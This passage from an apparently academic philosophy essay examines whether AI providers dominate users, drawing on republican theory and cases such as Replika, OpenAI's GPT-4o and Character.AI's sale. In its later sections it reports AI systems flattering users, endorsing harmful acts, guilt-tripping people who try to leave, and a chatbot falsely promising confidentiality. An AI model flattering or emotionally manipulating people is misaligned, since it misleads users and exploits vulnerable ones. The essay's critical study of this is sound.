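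Pettit may have conceded more to the critics than he needed to. In the 2024 chapter, one of several factors that determine the degree of domination is how "psychologically congenial" the powerful party finds intrusion. A founder who would hate to hurt a user would then dominate that user less than a spiteful one. That is sensible, but how congenial people find an action has a lot to do with how likely they are to do it. This factor is also hard to reconcile with Pettit's view that an inner restraint counts only if it disables the person.

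Cécile Laborde, another republican, gives probability an explicit role. In *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024), she describes unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference. She asks whether members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers are unfree because they believe they are. Her answer is a qualified yes that depends on which beliefs about the probability of interference are warranted.

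The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. How much a user should worry depends largely on the probability of interference. But that probability doesn't capture the complaint that the user is at someone's mercy, and Carter could accept that complaint while denying that it is about freedom.

### Cheap domination

In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (2019), Carter and Shnayderman argue that if the mere possibility of a constraint, however improbable, takes away freedom, then unfreedom is everywhere and nobody could ever be free in this sense. They are criticizing the view of Christian List and Laura Valentini, which lies between the liberal and republican ones. Christopher McCammon calls the corresponding problem for republicans "cheap domination". If domination were a permanent part of social life, it would make little sense to complain about it.

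The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes two examples of unused power. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but minds his own business, and Marilyn Friedman imagines a gifted persuader who could talk gullible people out of their savings. If the state's main task is to reduce domination, it is not clear why it should leave such people alone. Friedman proposes to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. But as Victoria Costa points out, a woman who avoids interference by ingratiating herself with a man would then not be dominated, even though republicans set out to explain cases like hers.

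Friedman's persuader is less far-fetched when it is an AI assistant, which may talk to millions of people while its provider decides what it should try to persuade them of. The republican objection has to be that nobody outside the company can check how it uses the assistant's persuasiveness, because objecting to persuasiveness alone would mean objecting to good teachers.

The coalition problem is the same worry applied to groups. Dowding points out that other people could always join forces to stop you. Kolodny thinks it plausible that you would suffer encroachment if everyone else, including companies and states, willed it. Besides his point about knowledge, Pettit replies that the objection confuses what an existing agent could do with the possibility that such an agent will come to exist.

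Kolodny builds on Simpson's argument about democracy, claiming that citizens could harm any fellow citizen just by ceasing to restrain the government. Pettit answers with the example of drivers, who avoid collisions together because each knows from the rules of the road what to do and what to expect from the others. It doesn't follow that they could attack cyclists together, because they have no shared plan for doing so. Lovett calls a group that is ready to act together, like the hostile racists in Pettit's café, a "latent team".

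In principle, every AI provider could refuse the same customer, but rival companies with no means of coordinating would not dominate that person as a group. A shared list of banned users would give them the means. Someone banned by one company might then be refused by all the others, without the companies discussing it.

Pettit's reply deals only with groups that don't yet exist, whereas the giant and the persuader already exist and may know what they could do.

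### A writing aid and a lifeline

Republicans have proposed several limits on which unused powers should count as reducing freedom, or as reducing it much. Two imaginary users of the same provider can serve as test cases. The provider may withdraw its assistant from either of them without giving a reason. One is a retired teacher who uses the assistant to polish letters. The other is a nearly blind man who uses it to pay his bills, renew his prescriptions and book his hospital visits.

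Pettit limits the standard to a list of basic liberties. Without the assistant, the teacher can still write to anyone about anything, though perhaps less well. The man may be unable to manage his own affairs for weeks, and managing your own affairs is on the list. So far, this limit correctly treats the man's case as more serious than the teacher's.

Judging each power separately by its seriousness works less well over time, for a reason Lazar (2021) explains in *Micro-domination*. Micro-domination, Tom O'Shea's term, is power over a series of choices that matter little individually but a great deal together. In O'Shea's example, the staff of a psychiatric ward decide when a patient may use the phone and whom the patient may spend time with. Lazar adds a factory manager who can give a worker the most repetitive tasks each week. These tasks do no lasting harm in a week but can cause injury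 over a career. Someone who assessed such powers one at a time might approve them all.

The teacher could suffer something similar. The assistant might start by toning down criticism of the local council, then a few months later discourage long letters, and after that steer the teacher away from certain subjects. Eventually the letters might no longer quite express what the teacher thinks. Birch's appeal panel would help little here, because no single change would be worth an appeal. Lazar makes the same point about complaints procedures in general, comparing them to fire alarms, which people don't pull over something small. Lazar recommends looking at the whole relationship over time, although it is often hard to know in advance how long a relationship will last.

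A different limit is social possibility, which counts only what someone can do without risking a penalty from others. This excludes the gentle giant's power, since the law punishes assault, and part of the persuader's, since the law punishes fraud. But it does not distinguish the teacher from the nearly blind man. If neither law nor custom penalises the provider for withdrawing its assistant, the provider has the same power over both.

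This limit also lets Carter object, because penalties work largely by making interference less likely. Nikolas Kirby raises the difficulty in the title of a 2016 article by asking how a disinterested gentle giant differs from a deterred criminal. A republican can answer that the giant's restraint depends on the giant, while the criminal's depends on other people. That difference is real as long as the criminal does not also control the police.

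For Gädeke, power over someone counts as domination only when the two have unequal status. If a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder, he briefly has power over his victim, but it would be strange to say that he dominates the slaveholder. By this standard, the provider may not dominate the nearly blind man, since it could treat a rich and well-connected customer the same way. Gädeke might reply that the man has lower status if society leaves him dependent on a company's goodwill for things that sighted people do for themselves.

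The status limit can also make a small loss serious. Suppose the provider withdrew its writing aid only from people who wrote in a particular dialect. Gädeke has a similar example, which Kolodny (2025) discusses in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*. A cab driver drives past a person of colour and picks up a white person further back in the queue. Nobody has a basic interest in catching a particular cab, but the driver's choice expresses a social hierarchy.

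Each of these limits misses something, so it may be better to set no minimum. Lazar defends this option with the example of bankers who have large guaranteed salaries but whose boss shares out the Christmas bonuses at will. They dress like the boss, laugh at the boss's jokes and even vote the same way. Lazar thinks the boss arguably dominates them, but that we should not care very much. Lazar also distrusts our sense of which relationships are harmless, because past republicans complained that rulers treated citizens like slaves, or men like women, yet they saw little wrong with how slaves and women were treated.

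On this view, the provider dominates the teacher slightly and the nearly blind man severely, which seems about right. But calling something domination then no longer shows that it is a serious injustice. One must also show how much the person stands to lose, which is often a question about welfare.

### Whether users have reason to be afraid

To pass Pettit's eyeball test, the two users must have no good reason to fear the provider or defer to it. Suppose the provider can close any account at any time without explanation. The teacher passes, because losing the writing aid would be a nuisance and another would probably do. The nearly blind man fails, because he has more to lose. If the provider charges him for something he didn't order, he has to consider what would happen to his prescriptions if he disputed the charge and lost his account, and he may decide it is safer to pay. He would then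 be deferring to the provider even though it has not threatened him.

A large company would not usually take revenge on one customer, and a fear has to be reasonable to count. Probability therefore still matters, since people have less reason to fear unlikely harms, but so does how much they could lose. A 1% yearly risk of a month without medicine justifies some caution, whereas the same risk of a month without help with letters does not. The prospect of disgrace may also restrain a company, though it probably protects a well-known journalist better than an unknown pensioner.

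Users may have more reason to fear mistakes than revenge. An automatic filter might mistake a user's innocent question about a drug dose for a sign of harmful intent and close the account. An honest mistake is a bit like a storm, in that nobody intended the harm, but once the user reports it, the company can choose whether to correct it. If nobody can make the company do so, the user has good reason to be very polite to avoid offending it.

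### Kolodny's alternative

Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood their own best examples. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that much of our political thinking rests on claims against inferiority, meaning each person's claim not to stand below another. On this account, slavery is wrong because the slave has a superior. In the 2025 replies, Kolodny calls the republican idea an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, protection from invasion and social hierarchy.

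In Kolodny's paper *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, a boss has good enough business reasons either to fire an employee or to keep him, and tells him that he can stay if he washes the boss's car. The boss could have fired him outright without wronging him, so the offer seems if anything to improve the employee's position, yet it still seems wrong. Kolodny argues that power over others is acceptable when it belongs to an office that serves impersonal reasons, and the holder uses no more discretion than those reasons require. A boss who uses the office to get his car washed makes the employee subject to him personally.

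Pettit replied in 2026 that domination and subordination are different complaints, and that slavery gives grounds for both. He objects that, on Kolodny's account, greater power subordinates someone only if the stronger party exercises or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it. A change in attitudes could then end the subordination without any change in the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. If he regretted that power and never used it, Pettit says, Nora could no longer complain of subordination, though Torvald would still dominate her. By the same reasoning, a user could escape subordination to a provider by treating its power as unimportant. This objection may depend on the wording of the book, because the definition in the workplace paper mentions no such attitudes. Under that definition, a person can be inferior to another simply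 by having less power over the other than the other has over them.

Pettit also says that, for Kolodny, only natural persons can subordinate anyone. Kolodny's view would then apparently not apply to relationships between users and companies. Kolodny's own texts confirm the restriction. In the workplace paper, he asks what it would even mean to have equal or inferior status with Procter and Gamble, and suggests that the question is a category mistake. In the 2025 replies, he repeats that only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to one another.

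But according to a footnote in the workplace paper, a person can be inferior to each member of a group because of the power each has as a member, as when a family owns a slave. Kolodny also counts the power to withhold goods from people or shape their environment. So a user may have a complaint against the executives who decide what the assistant does. The complaint would be especially clear if a manager offered to reopen the nearly blind man's account in return for a flattering review, which would parallel the car wash example.

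The complaint applies to some relationships more than others. Kolodny thinks one-off purchases do not create inferiority, because buyer and seller can go their separate ways. Someone who relies on an assistant every day has a more lasting relationship with the company that keeps changing it. Unlike a boss, though, a provider does not normally give its users orders, and Kolodny treats a hierarchy as less objectionable if people can easily leave it.

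Kolodny's view gives users the least ground for complaint when a company's managers follow impersonal rules and none of them gains personal power over users. If such a company withdrew the nearly blind man's assistant, Kolodny could still say he was entitled to better, since the theory also recognises claims to the means of leading a fulfilling life. But the man might have much the same claim on the state for help if the company had gone bankrupt. Only a republican would say he already had a complaint while the assistant was working perfectly.

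## Dependence on an assistant that someone else can change

Dependence can mean needing help or being at someone's mercy. If the provider went bankrupt, the nearly blind man would still need help with his bills, but he would no longer have to stay on good terms with the company. Similarly, a person who is bad at long division needs a calculator. Once they have bought one, the manufacturer cannot change how it divides. If they use an app instead, they need the help just as much, but they also depend on the app's owner, who can change it overnight.

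Republicans object when someone has uncontrolled power over a thing that another person needs, and the objection becomes serious when the person who needs it would lose a lot by doing without it. They do not object to need itself. People have always needed tools, teachers and each other, and a theory that counted all of this as unfreedom would make freedom require isolation.

### How leaving becomes expensive

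Suppose a self-employed gardener starts using an assistant to write quotes and chase unpaid invoices. In the first week, a rival product would suit her just as well. If the company doubled the price or ruined the product, she would simply try another, so its freedom to do these things gives it almost no power over her.

A year later, the assistant has stored notes on sixty clients, including who pays late and whose dog bites. A rival would start without these notes. She may be able to transfer them, but the rival might not use them in the same way. She has also formed habits, such as wording her requests so that the quote comes out right first time. A rival might be better at invoices, but she is used to this assistant and has become a little attached to it, because she talks to it over lunch in the van and likes its jokes.

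Meanwhile, she has become worse at pricing a job in her head. Experiments are needed to determine how often assistants have this effect. Losing the skill makes it harder for her to go back to a notebook but no harder to change companies. It therefore makes her dependent on assistants in general, whereas stored notes, habit and attachment make her dependent on this one.

Her brother works for the council's parks department and has to use whichever assistant the council bought. He can't stop using it without giving up his job, so it was hard to leave from the first day. He depends on both the council and the provider, and only the council can bargain with the provider.

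A rough calculation shows how exit cost turns a company's freedom to change its product into power over a user. Suppose moving to a rival would take the gardener thirty hours, and she values her time at $25 an hour. Moving would cost her $750, or about $31 a month over the next two years. If both companies charge $20 a month for equally good service, hers could raise its price to about $51 before she would save money by leaving. It could also keep the price at $20 and make the product worse by the same amount, perhaps by adding advertisements. She has some protection, because companies often charge everyone the same and new customers have nothing to lose by going elsewhere. But this doesn't protect her from changes that new customers won't notice, such as the company deleting half of her old notes.

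Losing the assistant would leave the gardener worse off than if she had never signed up, because she has let her own skills lapse and told her part-time bookkeeper that she no longer needs him. A provider might reply that withdrawing a service is only ceasing to help. A neighbour who has driven you to work for a year can stop without making you unfree, and the gardener's complaint would be weak if she simply ended up where she was before she signed up. But the neighbour would owe you more if you had sold your car because he kept offering lifts.

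Users also lose more by leaving an assistant when it is better than the alternatives. Providers can then truthfully say that people stay because the product is good. A republican can agree and add that who can change the assistant matters more as the assistant gets better.

### Lange's account of AI companions

According to the philosopher Benjamin Lange, attachment raises a further problem. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), he points out that philosophers have mostly asked whether a machine could be a real friend, and have paid less attention to the company that decides how it behaves.

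Lange sets out three conditions that ordinary friendships meet. *Independence* means that each person's contributions come from that person rather than from an outsider's specifications. *Non-control* means that no outsider can decide at will how either person behaves towards the other. *Non-substitutability* means that no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship officially continues. Meeting all three does not guarantee a good relationship, but Lange thinks the norms of personal relationships presuppose them.

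Ordinary human relationships can easily meet these conditions. A friend's upbringing shapes her character without making her less independent. A café manager can choose a barista's uniform but not her manner with the customers, and parents who dislike their nanny's temperament have to find another nanny. By contrast, the provider of an AI companion can change its temperament overnight and leave the old conversations in place, so the user's relationship with it fails all three conditions.

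The provider therefore has what Lange calls unilateral relationship revision power. It can change how the companion behaves from outside the conversation, where the user cannot hold it to account. Lange compares this with Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about this, she could not hold Cyrano to account for his words by talking to Christian.

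Lange thinks it is wrong, unless some weightier reason justifies it, for a company to design a product that invites people to treat it as a friend while keeping the power to change it. Suppose an investment firm trains its advisers to win clients' personal trust, with scripts for showing interest in their families and fears. The firm then owes those clients something, and a disclaimer in the small print does not remove that obligation. Even if the firm paid every client fairly and gave notice of every change, Lange would still object that it had encouraged expectations of personal loyalty that it was not set up to meet. The objection to the product likewise applies even if no update harms users, just as the objection to a kindly master applies even if he never whips anyone.

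Lange sees three consequences. A companion that asks about your divorce every evening seems to have made a commitment, but nobody in the conversation is obliged to keep it, which Lange calls normative hollowing. The second is displaced vulnerability: you confide in the companion, but the company controls what happens to your confidences and does not have to answer to you in the conversation. The third is structural irreconcilability: if an update changes the companion, nobody in the conversation can admit the wrong and make it up to you. The provider can reverse the update, but only as another product decision.

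The argument applies more weakly to general assistants. Lange holds a provider partly responsible for what users come to expect if it can foresee that they will treat its assistant as a friend and does nothing to discourage them.

### Whether this is more than domination

Lange accepts that the provider's power meets Pettit's 1997 conditions for arbitrary interference, but denies that the wrong is only domination. Lange argues that a company selling office software could have the same power over its product without encouraging anyone to expect loyalty. That company would dominate its users but would not commit this wrong.

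That example shows only that domination can occur without Lange's wrong. A republican could still say that the wrong is a special case of domination. To rule that out, Lange needs an example in which the wrong occurs without domination. Suppose the users of a companion elected an independent panel, and the provider could change nothing important without the panel's consent. The users would be subject to little or no uncontrolled power. But if the panel approved a change of personality, the companion would still be unable to answer for it, and the people who had confided in it might still feel led on. Lange's remarks about the investment firm suggest that something would still be wrong, and this seems right.

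However, what remains in that example may have little to do with power. Lange exempts a companion that runs on the user's own computer under the user's control, because no outsider can revise it. Such a companion can still say that it will always be there, and those words still bind nobody in the conversation. Hollowing therefore seems to come from the companion's inability to take on an obligation, which raises the sort of question about what machines are that Lange wanted to set aside. Displaced vulnerability fits the diagnosis better, since it largely disappears when there is no provider.

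Domination explains one of Lange's two complaints, that a company has uncontrolled power over something people confide in. Attachment makes this worse by making it harder to leave. Lange's other complaint is that the company invites people to treat a product as someone who can owe them something. That would be objectionable even if people used the product for a single evening and lost nothing by stopping.

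Lange also notes that people who understand their position may start to keep records, compare versions and look for alternatives. Lange suggests this may be rational, though to an outsider it can look like an unhealthy obsession with the assistant. A republican would see a similarity to the warehouse clerk who checks the employer's expression.

### Replika in February 2023

Replika, an app made by the company Luka, lets people talk to a companion that they name and design. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority told Luka to stop processing Italian users' data or risk a fine of about $21.5 million, citing dangers to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Conversation reported at the time that, within days, users in every country found erotic roleplay had stopped working, and that Luka had offered no explanation.

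Luka said it had never meant the app for explicit content, according to PC Gamer. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company could not yet make unfiltered conversation safe for everyone. Users replied that its advertisements had promised them erotic content, and The Decoder reported that they were collecting the advertisements as proof.

Users stood to lose much more than the subscription, which cost about $70 a year. They could not take their companions to another company, and many felt that they had already lost them. One user wrote on a Replika forum that there was no longer "a loving companion who was happy and excited to see me". Most users' only recourse was to protest, which partly worked. Mozilla Foundation's consumer review *Replika* records that Luka later restored the feature, but only for existing users.

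The change may still have been justified. The app did little to keep children out, and some users had complained that their companions were sexually aggressive. The regulator also acted as the kind of outside check that republicans say a powerful company needs. But Pettit would want users to share in that check, and they did not. Luka responded to an order about Italians' data by altering the companions of adults worldwide.

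### OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in its general assistant, ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave no advance notice because it expected the change to be subtle. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because a small group of trial users liked it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

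Users had unknowingly helped to cause the problem, because OpenAI had started to train the model on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. But someone who clicks thumbs-up on a kind reply is hardly asking for a more flattering assistant, let alone for everyone else to get one. Users influenced the update but had no control over it.

Most users could easily have left or waited a few days. That was little help to those who had already acted on the assistant's reckless encouragement, because people can only leave in response to a change they have noticed. OpenAI admitted that releasing the update was "the wrong call". Lange would say that this admission addressed users as customers rather than as people in a relationship. A republican would care more that users could not have stopped the release. Still, OpenAI used the same power to make the mistake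 and to correct it, so users would not have been better off with a company that could change nothing.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o entirely when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The model came back for paying subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to its eager-to-please manner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

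The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise in response to feedback from GPT-4o's admirers. Individual users had fifteen days' notice. Business and education customers could keep the model for seven more weeks in custom versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Old conversations continued with a newer model by default, the kind of replacement that Lange's non-substitutability condition rules out. On 11 March, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 as well.

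Software developers could still pay to connect their own programs to GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users therefore tried to rebuild what they were losing. This made leaving ChatGPT easier for people with the necessary skills, although OpenAI still controlled the underlying model.

OpenAI treated these users better than Luka had treated Replika's, since it told them in advance when and why it would retire the model. A company also can't reasonably keep every old model running forever. But OpenAI had given in to a large group of paying customers in August, and by January only one user in a thousand was still choosing the model each day. Those who remained were probably the most attached to it and had the most to lose, but there were too few of them to have the same influence.

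### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people invent characters and talk to them, had already made large changes without its users' agreement. Some were probably for the better, such as its 2025 decision to stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In 2026, users found that the company's ownership could change too.

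On 18 September, Character.AI announced that its chief executive was leaving for Disney and expected some of the technical staff to follow. *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026) offered users little assurance beyond saying that the app was "still live and online". The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. Their subscriptions would continue for the time being. They could delete their accounts or download their data, so a user who left could keep a record of what a character had written but not the character itself.

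According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), published on 5 November, users could formally object by writing to the bankruptcy court in Delaware by 18 November, provided they followed its rules and sent copies to several sets of lawyers. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to open the bidding for the platform, which left users four days to object to a buyer whose owner had not been identified. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company had been set up the day before it was chosen, and that Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret until the judge insisted on a name.

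The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed a proposed sale covering more than 21 million American Character.AI accounts, about a tenth of them belonging to minors. The sale included conversations about self-harm with characters that posed as therapists. Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money, but the states complained that the deal would not require the buyer to follow that policy or delete data on request (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

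Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai told users on 2 December that the buyer would keep the platform running, preserve their accounts and conversations, and receive no data from under-18s' accounts. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

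If the platform had closed because nobody could afford to run it, its users would have lost it through no one's ill will. But selling their conversations along with it was a choice that outsiders could contest. The judge forced the backer to reveal its identity, and the terms announced after the states objected excluded minors' data. This is the closest any of these events came to republican control, but officials and a judge exercised that control, while most users could only watch or delete their accounts.

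When consumer groups tested a Character.AI "therapist", it promised more, telling them that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). This is an especially clear example of normative hollowing. The sale also illustrates the risk of relying on a kind master. Abolitionists pointed out that a kind master might die or fall into debt, and the slaves would then go to whoever paid. Character.AI's users were not property and could leave, but they too had reason not to rely on the present owner's good intentions for their security.

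### When an assistant replaces a person

All this counts against relying on an assistant, but almost everyone already relies on other people before they have one. The nearly blind man relied on his sister to read his letters, so she knew what he spent, and when they quarrelled his letters went unread. A woman who cannot read the language of the country she lives in may depend on her husband to tell her what the immigration office wants. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have to take the landlord's word about the lease.

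A nearly blind man who relied on his sister to read his letters can instead have an assistant read them aloud, translate them or explain his lease. Republicans should take this independence from a relative seriously, because wives at the mercy of husbands are among their central examples. The assistant's provider can harm him too, but it has no quarrel with him and does not expect him to be grateful. His sister's power was also harder to escape, because she mattered to him in other ways.

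On the other hand, he can tell his sister that she has hurt him, and the rest of the family can take his side. Lange's three conditions hold for her. She also has power over only one brother, whereas a provider's mistake can affect millions of people on the same day.

Whether relying on an assistant instead of another person reduces domination depends on what that person and the assistant's provider could each do to the user, what would stop them, and how hard it would be to leave. A woman who relied on her husband to translate her letters gains a great deal by using an assistant instead. He could lie about a letter that decides whether she may stay in the country, and nobody would know. The provider could mistranslate it, but she can check the translation with a rival's assistant in a minute. This assumes that the phone is hers. If the account is in her husband's name and he can read her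 questions, he controls the assistant too. For the same reason, an employee would be unwise to ask the company's own assistant about unpaid overtime.

An assistant does the most good when the older sources of help remain. While the nearly blind man has both his sister and the assistant, he can lose either one without disaster, so neither has much power over him. If his sister moves away, he again depends on one party. Many people can lose an alternative at once without anyone intending it, even though each person's decision may have been sensible. As customers let an assistant handle their banking and stop telephoning, the bank has less reason to keep its telephone line open, and those who would rather telephone lose the choice.

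People who escape different masters may all end up with the same one. If ten thousand women have an AI assistant read their letters to them instead of relying on their husbands, each may be freer, but the company that runs the assistant gains an influence over what they all understand that no husband had. Assessing domination one person at a time would show the improvement but might miss this concentration of power.

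### What competition can do

If several companies offer good assistants, users can threaten to leave, and that threat may protect them as well as a second employer nearby would protect a warehouse clerk. The best evidence for relying on the market is OpenAI's reversal in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and, after complaints from paying customers, agreed within about a day to restore it for them. Few regulators could have achieved that so quickly.

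But competition protects people only against losing what a rival can replace. No other company could supply GPT-4o, or the companion that a Replika user had talked to for years. The people who depend on a product most are also the least able to threaten to leave, and a company that knows its customers well can probably tell who they are. It could offer new customers a bargain while neglecting those who can't easily leave.

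The gardener's case suggests that ease of switching matters more than the number of rivals. If she could move her notes and settings in one hour instead of thirty, moving would cost her $25, and the most her provider could overcharge her would fall from about $31 a month to about $1. Five more rivals would help her much less if moving to any of them still took thirty hours. An easier move would not restore her skill at pricing jobs, though, so she would still need some company's assistant.

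A user could avoid depending on providers by running a downloaded model, but she would need suitable equipment and the patience to maintain it, and many people have neither.

Competition helps her brother least, because the council is the customer and the providers compete to please it. The council may choose an assistant for its price or for how closely it lets managers watch the staff. If he wants a say in that choice, his union can probably help him more than another provider could.

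## Manipulation as a form of interference

The gardener can threaten to leave only over changes that she notices. Suppose she asks her assistant which hedge trimmer to buy, and it recommends one whose maker has paid the provider for the recommendation. She would probably not notice, and she might like the trimmer. Most people would still say that the provider had manipulated her. Pettit lists manipulation as a way to interfere, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and some familiar kinds are hard to classify as interference.

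### What manipulation is

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator covertly exploits someone's weaknesses of thought or feeling to steer their decision. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, and coercion leaves them without an acceptable alternative. On this account, the provider manipulated the gardener because it took advantage of her trust and hid the payment.

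Manipulators often hide what they are doing, but they don't always need to. A mother sighs that she will be spending Christmas alone again, and her son books the train even though he knows she is trying to make him feel guilty. Michael Klenk therefore defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants to change what someone does and does not care whether the method shows them a good reason to do it. By this definition, a provider manipulates people if it trains an assistant to keep them talking and does not care whether the assistant does so through good conversation or guilt.

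Klenk's account suits assistants well, because training can reward whatever methods work without anyone at the company planning a deception. This also makes the account harder for republicans to use, because Pettit's interferer acts knowingly and a careless company may not know which methods its assistant has learned. As with Maas's biased systems, the republican complaint would have to be about the company's known power over training. The account may also be too broad, since it could count advertising jingles as manipulation because their writers do not usually care about giving anyone good reasons.

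Some writers, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, think manipulation fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection. Capasso, in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, replies that manipulators can make use of that capacity by presenting correct arguments or just a large amount of information.

### Flattery and guilt

Pettit describes misrepresentation as leaving you "forming your will in the dark". The paid recommendation fits this description. An assistant would also misrepresent the options if it praised one trimmer at length and dismissed its rivals in half a sentence each. Even if every word were true, the gardener would come away with a false idea of how the trimmers compare.

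Flattery only sometimes misrepresents an option. If the assistant tells the gardener that an overpriced quote is excellent, it misrepresents the option of sending the quote. But suppose that on the day her subscription comes up for renewal, it tells her she is good company. She knows the price and what she will get, and she renews because the compliment has put her in a good mood. The compliment may be insincere, but it has not misled her about the subscription.

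Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed one of their own quarrels with a chatbot. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

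Most of this is misrepresentation, because people got a mistaken idea of what they had done and so of whether to apologise. The experiments measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they later did. They also show that widely used models flatter people, but not that a company wanted them to. As with OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, users' preference for agreeable answers may encourage flattery, but the company decides whether to train on that preference.

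Appeals to guilt are harder to classify. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the companion replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as if it were physically holding them back. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app. Since most people stop typing once they have said goodbye, the absolute increase may still be small.

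If an AI companion says it will be lonely and the user believes it, the companion has misrepresented the option of leaving. But many users feel guilty without believing it. Pettit could call the guilt a penalty, which replaces "leave" with "leave and feel bad", but then a friend who truthfully says "I'll miss you" would be interfering too. He could add that such penalties are usually trivial, which seems right when a user chats for an extra minute, but less right when a lonely person stays up until three every night because the companion pleads with them. Someone else's will then has a good deal of control over what that person does, even though they understand their options perfectly well. Republicans who object to the doorkeeper have reason to object to this as well, but Pettit's list does not make it easy to classify it as interference.

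This audit is unusual because it found manipulation in products that people already use. It can't show whether a designer chose the tactics or the model learned them in training. Either way, the companies, unlike users, can read the same farewells and stop the manipulation.

### Who can complain about the hedge trimmer

The gardener can complain that the provider manipulated her, perhaps into buying a worse trimmer. A baker who has only ever had honest advice from the same assistant can complain that the provider could manipulate him whenever it liked. A firm that makes a better trimmer can complain that the provider is steering thousands of buyers at once, even if it changed very few of their decisions. Republicans care most about the baker's complaint, because it applies even when the provider has manipulated no one.

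In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2022) doubt that people in the gardener's position usually have much to complain about. By automated influence they mean using AI to gather and analyse people's data and then target them with something meant to shape their behaviour, such as an advertisement. They think some of this is manipulative, and that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. But an online advertisement is unlikely to work on any particular person, and the stakes are usually low. Even a political advertisement that changes someone's vote makes almost no difference to that person, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. They make an exception for people whose whole picture of the world has changed because of what a platform showed them.

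Benn and Lazar also argue that manipulation wrongs its victim less when it was unlikely to work. Suppose an advertiser successfully manipulates Bill with a method that nearly always works, and Carol with one that nearly always fails. If Carol's complaint were as serious as Bill's, then everyone on whom Carol's method failed would have a complaint almost as serious, because trying to wrong someone is not much better than succeeding. That would be absurd, so Carol's complaint must be weaker than Bill's. The claim about failed attempts is the easiest to dispute, because someone who scrolled past the advertisement has lost nothing, whereas Carol bought the product. Benn and Lazar themselves say that the odds affect only how much Carol was disrespected, not how much her autonomy was damaged.

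Benn and Lazar think the serious problem is the combined effect on many people. An attempt that will probably fail with each person can still shift a group by a percentage point or two, which can decide an election. They call this stochastic manipulation, and it gives a few people power over whole populations. Even where the methods don't work, citizens who suspect that others have fallen for them will be less willing to debate in good faith, and only the companies know how well the methods work. So Benn and Lazar make a complaint similar to the trimmer firm's, that nobody has given these companies legitimate authority to exercise such power.

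Helder (2026), in *Non-domination as a barely fulfillable aspiration under surveillance capitalism*, answers them on behalf of the individual. Helder concedes that an advertisement with a small chance of success hardly dominates the person who sees it, but argues that search results and news feeds are different. The company that provides them selects their content for its own profit, and users can neither contest the selection nor hold anyone to account for it. Helder concludes that the company dominates anyone who relies on them for information, even if the selection happens to suit that person.

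A newspaper editor also selects stories with an eye to profit, and few people would say that the editor dominates the readers. But the readers all see the same front page, so they can discuss it and complain to the editor, whereas nobody else sees your feed. This difference supports Helder's argument, and it applies even more strongly to an assistant, which gives its advice in private.

*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* disputes the claim that users have little or no control over automated influence, citing evidence on targeted advertising and research on how people control their attention. If this is right about advertising, it poses little problem for republicans, because an advertiser whose methods work on one person in five hundred can't interfere at will with any particular person. A provider's power over a particular user therefore depends partly on how well its methods work,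 and conversation seems to work a good deal better than advertising.

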